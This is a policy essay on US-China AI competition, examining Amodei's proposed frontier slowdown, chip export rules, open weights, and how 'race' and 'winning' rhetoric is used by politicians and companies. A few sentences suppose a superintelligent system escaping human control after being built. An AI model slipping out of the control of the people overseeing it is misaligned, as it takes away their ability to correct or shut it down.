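On superintelligence, Leavy is right about any slowdown longer than the lead, and Amodei agrees. They disagree about shorter slowdowns. The AI blogger Zvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks the United States is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions. He thinks the lead is longer than Amodei does, especially if the question is whether China could push the frontier much further by itself. By the arithmetic, even today's lead is long enough for one or two waits, but not for the year or two that Amodei would ideally like.

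Leavy has a stronger case on open weights. He notes that people downloaded Qwen, Alibaba's family of open models, three billion times in six months. Since nobody can recall published weights, a regulator that could withdraw unsafe models would have good reason to stop American companies from publishing their strongest ones. Companies below the frontier would be exempt, and many foreign customers want a cheap model more than the best one, so the United States could still compete in open models, though not with its most capable systems.

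The plan could greatly benefit China if Washington adopted the slowdown but failed to enforce the restrictions. Tighter controls also risk Chinese retaliation. According to NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower*, American companies need Chinese rare earths for precision-guided missiles and drones, and Beijing guaranteed supplies under a truce with Trump in return for lower tariffs. Washington still issued its rule on rented compute in November, but it might enforce the rule weakly if it feared losing those supplies.

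### A plan that suits the company in front

David Sacks had accused Anthropic of using fear to influence regulators even before the pacing essays, according to The Decoder's January article *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI*. Yann LeCun, a prominent AI researcher, made a similar charge and said the resulting rules would mainly hurt open models. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, shares Amodei's worry about a commercial race to the bottom but doesn't want the company winning that race to set the pace. He points out that Anthropic was boasting of a potential market worth $30 trillion ahead of its share sale.

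Anthropic gains commercially from limits on its Chinese rivals. Kumari cites data showing that some Chinese models can handle about 75 percent of the engineering tasks one company tracks, at around a fifth of the cost of American models. Weaker Chinese competition would let Anthropic charge more. Fewer chips for China could also mean more chips for Anthropic, which, like other AI companies, is short of them.

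The domestic rules are harder to explain as self-interest. The waiting period would most burden whichever company had just built the strongest model, which is often Anthropic. Amodei also wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws, and companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness even if they followed the rules. A company trying to protect itself through regulation would usually ask for the opposite. The sequel also partly answers Karpf, since it proposes letting public authorities block models and says that nobody should rely on large technology companies to regulate themselves.

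Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, worries about those authorities for a different reason. He told readers that the essay discusses controlling AI at length without addressing how to control the officials who could switch it off. He also warned that established companies with large legal teams would end up writing the rules. Exempting smaller companies reduces that risk, although a newcomer would have to comply in full as soon as it reached the frontier.

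Anthropic benefits from the chip controls whether or not it ever slows down, which is a good reason to get independent estimates of how much lead they provide. Its support for the waiting period deserves more trust, because a binding wait would go against its interests.

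## How political language joins these positions

On 13 September 2026, the day after Amodei published his call for a slowdown, a reporter at a golf tournament in Ireland asked President Trump whether the AI industry should slow down. Trump replied that the United States was leading China and that he wanted to keep it that way "because whoever wins AI wins". *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (Superville and Tang, 2026) reports that he also thought winning would help address the technology's risks, and that he blamed warnings about AI on unnamed "negative forces".

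Amodei and Jensen Huang also want the United States to stay ahead of China, but they disagree about restricting Chinese access to chips, and Amodei disagrees with Trump about how fast to develop AI. Almost everyone in Washington shares the goal of beating China, so stating it does little to resolve these disagreements.

*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) collects statements of this kind and examines how politicians and companies use them to argue against regulation. *When the Chips Are Down* (2026), by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and three co-authors, traces how technology companies used the race with China to promote their policies. One of the four drew on it for *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, published in Transformer. The table also includes remarks by Amodei from Reuters' *China’s Global Times blasts Anthropic’s calls to slow AI*.

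| Speaker | Words | Policy defended | Unstated premise | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vice-President JD Vance, February 2025 | Excessive regulation "could kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off" | Deregulation | Safety rules slow companies down enough to matter | Abiri |
| OpenAI, March 2025 | The Chinese Communist Party is "determined to overtake us by 2030" | No separate state laws on AI | China gains whatever time American companies spend on compliance | Abiri |
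| Nvidia, 2025 | America "wins" by "sharing our technologies with the world" | Chip sales | Buyers who depend on American chips won't use them to overtake America | Transformer |
| American Edge Project, a group funded by Meta, 2025 | A patchwork of state laws would "give China an opportunity to surge ahead" | No separate state laws on AI | Chinese rules slow Chinese companies less | Transformer |
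| Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, 2026 | What really threatens AI safety is a global standard set by "any nation other than the United States" | American rules instead of international ones | The American standard will be a safe one | Transformer |
| Anthropic, May 2026 | It is "essential that the US and its allies stay ahead" | Chip bans | The leader will use its lead well | Anthropic |
| Dario Amodei, September 2026 | The "toughest dilemma" is what to do if China doesn't slow down | Pacing, with tighter chip controls | Companies will spend the extra time on safety | Reuters |
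| President Trump, September 2026 | "Whoever wins AI wins" | No slowdown | The contest has an end, and the winner stays in control | Superville and Tang |

Some of these people disagree because they mean different things by winning. AI Frontiers' *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?* distinguishes military from economic victory. A government preparing for a war fought with AI would guard its best systems even from friendly countries, where smugglers might divert the chips or spies might break into the data centres. A government that sees AI as something like oil would care more about markets and supply.

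US chip policy depends on what the government means by winning the race, as the change of administration in 2025 showed. According to Transformer, the Biden administration feared that the first country to reach AGI would gain lasting dominance, and it restricted China's access to chips to stop it from getting there. Several of Trump's advisers rejected that premise, including Sriram Krishnan, who called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction". Winning then came to mean selling American technology as widely as possible, and Washington relaxed some of the controls while continuing to talk about the same race.

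Trump's July 2025 Action Plan had the tagline "Winning the Race" on its cover. Phenomenal World's *Great Power Antinomies* (2025) points out that his administration also angered national security experts that summer by resuming some Nvidia sales to China. BIS included both ideas in its announcement of the November 2026 rule on rented compute. According to NDTV Profit's *China Threatens Countermeasures After US Shuts Its 'Rent-A-Chip' Loophole*, BIS wanted the world to adopt American technology for legitimate commerce and wanted to keep sensitive computing power from uses that threaten national security. These aims are compatible for a hospital in Brazil but conflict for a Chinese internet company that both runs a shopping site and trains frontier models. Talk of winning doesn't help an official decide which aim should take priority in that case.

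### A race without a finish line

In late September 2026 Trump said at the White House that the race with China would have only a winner and a loser. The Russian newspaper Moskovsky Komsomolets reported the speech in *Назван исход гонки в ИИ по версии Трампа* (2026) and noted that he gave no dates or terms for the race.

A finish line affects which risks seem worth taking. A runner who collapses just after crossing it has still won, so it makes sense to risk collapsing. But a country that built superintelligence first and lost control of it a month later would have won nothing. Without a finish line, a lead is worth only what a country can do with it while it lasts.

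Anthropic rejects the word "race" for this reason, but in announcing its 2028 scenarios it set a deadline instead, writing that there is "only a limited period of time" to set the conditions of the competition. The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now-or-never moment for Washington* notes that the paper came out during Trump's May visit to China, while Congress was debating chip exports. A deadline creates much the same urgency as a race, since in both cases a government that waits loses.

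*Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, from the newsletter ChinAI, compares Anthropic's views on China to religious dogma, held without regard to contrary evidence. That seems too harsh, because Anthropic explains how compute could turn a temporary lead into a growing one, and independent estimates of Huawei's output are close to the one it cites. But the company hasn't said what evidence would persuade it that the window is longer than it thinks, which makes its deadline hard to check or dispute.

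Talk of a single race also obscures who is competing. *The Great AI Game*, from the Austrian foreign-policy institute oiip, describes two contests with different rules and stakes, rather than countries climbing one ladder at different speeds. Ó hÉigeartaigh, quoted by Amadori and colleagues, goes further and says the only real race to AGI is among mostly American companies. If he is right, beating China is a poor explanation for much of the hurry, because OpenAI and Google would still be racing each other if China stopped.

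### A lead with no fixed measure

Bessent told CNBC in November 2026 that the Chinese were "probably many years behind" in chips. In the same interview, covered in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he said American laboratories had to keep their technological lead as the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. A viewer could easily have concluded that Chinese models were also years behind, although the American lead in models is closer to half a year.

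Abiri measures the American lead using Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare answers from different models, and by this measure the lead looks tiny. The best American model's advantage over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3 percent in January 2024 to 1.7 percent in February 2025. Neither figure measures how long a Chinese laboratory would need to catch up.

A speaker can truthfully describe the American lead as many years in chips, half a year in the date at which models reach a given ability, or 2 percent in people's preferences between answers. Politicians can use either a long lead or a short one as a reason not to slow down. They can argue that a long lead shows the current policy is working and should continue, or that a short lead leaves no time to spare. Trump's statement that the United States is leading is compatible with both arguments. Anyone who says "we are ahead" in a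 debate about pacing needs to say what they are measuring and how many months the lead is, because the length of a safe pause depends on that lead.

### How a choice becomes a necessity

*Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) analyses the US Senate's hearings on AI oversight in 2023 and 2024. Industry witnesses told senators that AI was inevitable, but also so fragile that it would stagnate under anything but very permissive rules. Taken literally, these claims conflict, because regulation could not stop an inevitable technology.

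In a consistent version of the argument, AI will arrive somewhere whatever Washington does, but strict US rules could mean that it arrives in China first. That is a claim about how fast China would move if America slowed down, and it needs evidence about Chinese chips, money and intentions. Calling AI inevitable lets a speaker skip that evidence. It also leaves out the people who order chips, approve export licences and start training runs. AI Now Institute's *AI Arms Race 2.0* criticises a "common sense" that credits the technology with agency and momentum of its own.

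In 2023, for example, Amodei told Congress that pausing American development would only hand power to "adversaries who do not share our values" (quoted in Abiri). Three years later he proposed a slowdown, and his company postponed a training run. He had new evidence and may have been right both times, but that means his earlier statement was a judgement about whether a pause would do more harm than good in 2023.

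Rendall and colleagues cite the US decision to let China buy H200 chips as a sign that the government has not consistently raced. A government that believed it had no choice but to do everything possible to reach superintelligence first would hardly have allowed those sales.

### Calling everything "Super Intelligence"

After the Washington summit in September 2026, the White House said that Trump and Xi had agreed to use the term "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Bessent now says "SI". In this usage, the term covers both programs that recommend videos and hypothetical machines that could outthink every living scientist.

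The new name, Super Intelligence, refers to something different from superintelligence, but the similarity makes a familiar kind of bad argument easier. Someone could argue that selling an H200 hands over a weapon that may decide wars, because superintelligence may decide wars and an H200 runs Super Intelligence. That conclusion doesn't follow, though there may be other good reasons not to sell the chip. Someone could also make warnings about superintelligence sound like a fear of office software by saying that Super Intelligence already summarises patients' records. One headline has already called the language models of Moonshot and its competitors "flagship Chinese SI models".

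The name also makes it harder to tell what governments have promised. Bessent said Trump and Xi had agreed in Shenzhen that people should always be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes". If SI means machines far beyond human ability, the promise covers nothing that either army has today. If it means all AI, it covers the software that helps a drone choose a target, which would be a serious restriction. He then described the agreement more narrowly, as applying to "major military actions", and later to the launch of major operations. A drone strike on one vehicle might fall under his first description but not the others.

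### Race talk as a case against safety rules

Abiri, who teaches law at Peking University, calls the idea that countries must give up safety oversight to win the AI race the "Regulation Sacrifice". Senator Ted Cruz expressed this idea in 2025 when he announced a hearing on AI, saying that the way to beat China was to out-innovate it and "not saddle AI developers with European-style regulations". That May the House passed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation, which supporters said was necessary to beat China, but the ban didn't become law.

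While many critics dispute that there is a race, Abiri accepts the goal of national security and asks whether deregulation would serve it. It would do so only if extra speed produces a lasting lead, safety rules cause serious delay, and the country gains more security from being first than it loses by releasing poorly tested systems.

Abiri cites the narrowing gap between American and Chinese models on Chatbot Arena as evidence against a lasting lead. The gap narrowed even though the United States had about ten times as much AI computing power as China, and private investors put $109 billion into American AI in 2024, nearly 12 times the Chinese figure. Knowledge spreads through open models, theft and researchers who change jobs. The cost of running a model of a given ability also fell 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024.

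This evidence shows that a single burst of speed won't keep a country ahead for long. Even so, American companies have stayed roughly half a year ahead by continually releasing better models. Abiri's conclusion that early advantages won't last is sound for any one model but less convincing for the country as a whole.

Abiri's evidence on delay comes mostly from other industries. Britain's financial regulator lets companies test new products under supervision, which cut the time to authorisation by 40 percent. In the United States, the median review of a new drug fell from 26.6 months to 9.9 after Congress let the regulator charge drug companies fees and the regulator adopted fixed timetables. These examples show that well-designed rules can work faster than badly designed ones. But 9.9 months is longer than the American lead in models, so the comparison would not reassure a frontier developer.

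In the more relevant Chinese example, regulators held back Baidu's ERNIE Bot for about six months while they completed a security assessment. Abiri uses the case to show that Chinese companies also face rules, which undermines the claim that only American companies would suffer from regulation. But the case also shows that a safety review can take as long as the whole American lead. Later Chinese models cleared the process within weeks once the paperwork was standard.

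Abiri is most persuasive on security. If rivals can copy a new ability within months, an American company that skips safety work gets a brief advantage, after which everyone has the ability without the safeguards. Abiri worries about hacking and disinformation in the near term, then about help with biological weapons, and eventually about AI that nobody can control. This argument gets stronger as the American lead shrinks, so people who justify deregulation by saying that China is only weeks behind weaken their own case.

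Abiri finds a milder version of the same pattern in China. In July 2023 the Chinese government dropped a plan to license every generative AI service in advance, though it kept security assessments and strict rules on content. The article's title refers to the way each country can use the other's leniency to justify its own. Abiri concedes that Chinese policymaking is opaque, so scholars have to infer motives from public statements. This evidence is not enough to establish the article's claim that all three promises of deregulation are false, but it does show that advocates of deregulation have assumed things they needed to prove.

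### What companies gain from the race

Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, told Transformer that it is an open secret in Washington that you can "attach the word China to anything" and get it done. The companies' requests support her claim. When the government asked for ideas for the 2025 Action Plan, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times and invoked it in every proposal, including one to loosen copyright restrictions on training data.

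OpenAI had already used the argument in 2017, when Sam Altman told US intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars in government funding to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. In 2018, Mark Zuckerberg warned senators that limits on facial recognition would leave American companies behind Chinese ones. The day after Trump's inauguration, Alexandr Wang, then the head of Scale AI, bought a full-page newspaper advertisement telling him that "America Must Win the AI War". Scale AI had received a $249 million deal from the Defense Department in 2022.

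Investors used the same argument against regulation. Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website claiming that a California bill on safety testing would "let China take the lead on AI". In August 2025 the firm and Greg Brockman of OpenAI launched a political fund that raised more than $100 million. One of its aims was to oppose policies that it said would help China gain superiority in AI.

This is good evidence that companies profit from talking about a race, but weaker evidence that the talk caused the policies. The ban on state AI laws failed despite the China argument, and Nvidia and Anthropic want incompatible chip policies. A participant in Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI race?* suggested that in the United States "race" is partly a rationalisation of policy already chosen, but accepted that some people on both sides sincerely see a race. Such rationalisation would explain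 why people kept using the slogan when chip policy changed.

The critics also have connections. Transformer discloses that its main funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly called Open Philanthropy. The foundation also funded two research organisations that influenced the Biden administration's thinking on AI, and it has close links to Anthropic. The Transformer article still criticises both Anthropic and those chip controls.

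Nvidia would benefit from chip sales whether or not they helped the United States. Its financial interest doesn't make its argument for the sales false, but its support is almost no evidence for or against their helping the country.

### What Beijing calls it

In an editorial reported by Reuters, China's state-run Global Times called Amodei's September essay a "Cold War playbook" that used safety as a cover for holding China back. It added that shutting China out would increase the risk of people losing control of AI. Amodei did ask for tighter chip controls alongside a slowdown. But the "Cold War" label is a claim about his motives and doesn't answer his argument that self-improving AI is dangerous. The Chinese government has itself warned of similar dangers.

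When BIS published the rule on rented compute, China's commerce ministry expressed "strong dissatisfaction and firm opposition" and threatened countermeasures, according to The Straits Times' *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions*. Foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun called the rule "economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction", according to Global Times' *Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China’s access to AI chips*. He described the restricted business as normal trade, a phrase that leaves out the smuggling and the Chinese army's use of AI.

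Xi Jinping prefers to talk about responsibility. Business Today reports that at the September summit he said the United States and China had to ensure that AI is developed "for good" and stays "under human control", and warned against turning their relationship into a zero-sum contest. He has also used more competitive language, telling Party leaders in 2018 that China had to occupy the high ground in critical AI technologies.

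"Human control" is as ambiguous as "winning". It can mean that people can correct a system or switch it off, which is what safety researchers want. It can also mean that the state decides what the system may say, and Chinese rules already require generative AI to follow "core socialist values". The US and Chinese governments can therefore both sign a statement supporting human control while disagreeing about who should have it.

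American political language may also make caution harder to defend in China. Sacks was in Shanghai for a conference when the Trump administration published the Action Plan, which opens with the statement that the United States is in a race for global dominance in AI. One Chinese participant told a meeting there that this line made things very hard for people in China arguing for safety guardrails. This is only one person's remark, but it is harder to argue for slowing down when a rival has announced that it intends to dominate.

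### Two summits and one export rule

At their Washington summit in September 2026, Trump and Xi agreed to create a channel for handling AI incidents and to speed up work on crisis communication between their militaries. CBS News reported no major breakthrough, though analysts thought the new working groups could keep disputes from escalating.

BIS published its rule on 16 November, three days before the two men met again in Shenzhen. The Business Times' *US chip curbs force Xi Jinping to weigh response before Trump summit* (2026) describes how the rule put at risk a tacit bargain in which Washington held off on new technology restrictions and China kept critical minerals flowing. The bargain was already strained because American officials thought too few rare-earth magnets were arriving. Investors expected the rule to have some effect. On 17 November, shares in Z.AI fell 6.8 percent, while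 those of the Chinese chipmaker SMIC rose as much as 9 percent.

Xi still met Trump at the airport with a hug. Trump called him a friend and sat down to talks alongside Bessent and Secretary of State Marco Rubio, whose departments had helped draft the rule, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. The rule took effect the same day. By Bessent's account, the leaders also agreed at this meeting on human involvement in military decisions. Xi and President Biden had already agreed in 2024 that people should control the use of nuclear weapons.

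The agreements and the rule don't contradict each other. Two rivals can compete and still want to avoid an accidental war, as Bessent argued when he said the military agreement had nothing to do with competition. The incident channel requires little of either government, and nobody has announced a way to check whether people are involved in the other side's military decisions. The export rule, however, costs American companies sales and risks Chinese retaliation, so it is better evidence of Washington's priorities than the warm words in Shenzhen.

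Trump's actions were still less extreme than his language. Someone who thought that every Chinese gain was an American loss would have little reason to set up a channel that helps both countries. Xi's government was more competitive than his speeches. It kept H200s out of China to protect Chinese chipmakers while he warned against a zero-sum contest.

### When the shorthand is fair

Politicians have to be brief, and "race" can be reasonable shorthand for a competition in which each side speeds up because of the other. Ferguson (2026), a historian at the Hoover Institution, uses it this way to describe two barely controlled races, one between companies and the other between superpowers. His description emphasizes the lack of rules and doesn't depend on there being a finish line. Graylin, in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, questions whether there is a finish line but accepts that the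 competition with China is real.

One way to test a slogan is to ask its user to replace "win" or "lead" with a claim that could turn out to be false. David Sacks passes because he defined winning as American technology having about 80 percent of the world market in five years. People who disagree with that goal can still check whether the country is getting closer to it and whether selling chips to China helps. Amodei also passes when he says that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead, because he measures the lead in months.

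Vance's warning about excessive regulation is weaker, because everyone opposes excessive regulation and the dispute is over which rules are excessive, which his warning doesn't address. OpenAI's appeal to China in its copyright proposal might be fair shorthand, because Chinese laboratories could gain from training on material that American ones can't use. But OpenAI would have to show how much weaker its models would be without the material, and why that matters more than the rights of the people who made it.

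Trump's claim that "whoever wins AI wins" does not work as an argument unless he says what the winner gains. If he means a decisive military advantage, his officials need to explain why they were willing to license hundreds of thousands of advanced chips to China. If he means market share, slowing frontier development by a few months would do little damage, and he has given no reason to reject such a slowdown.
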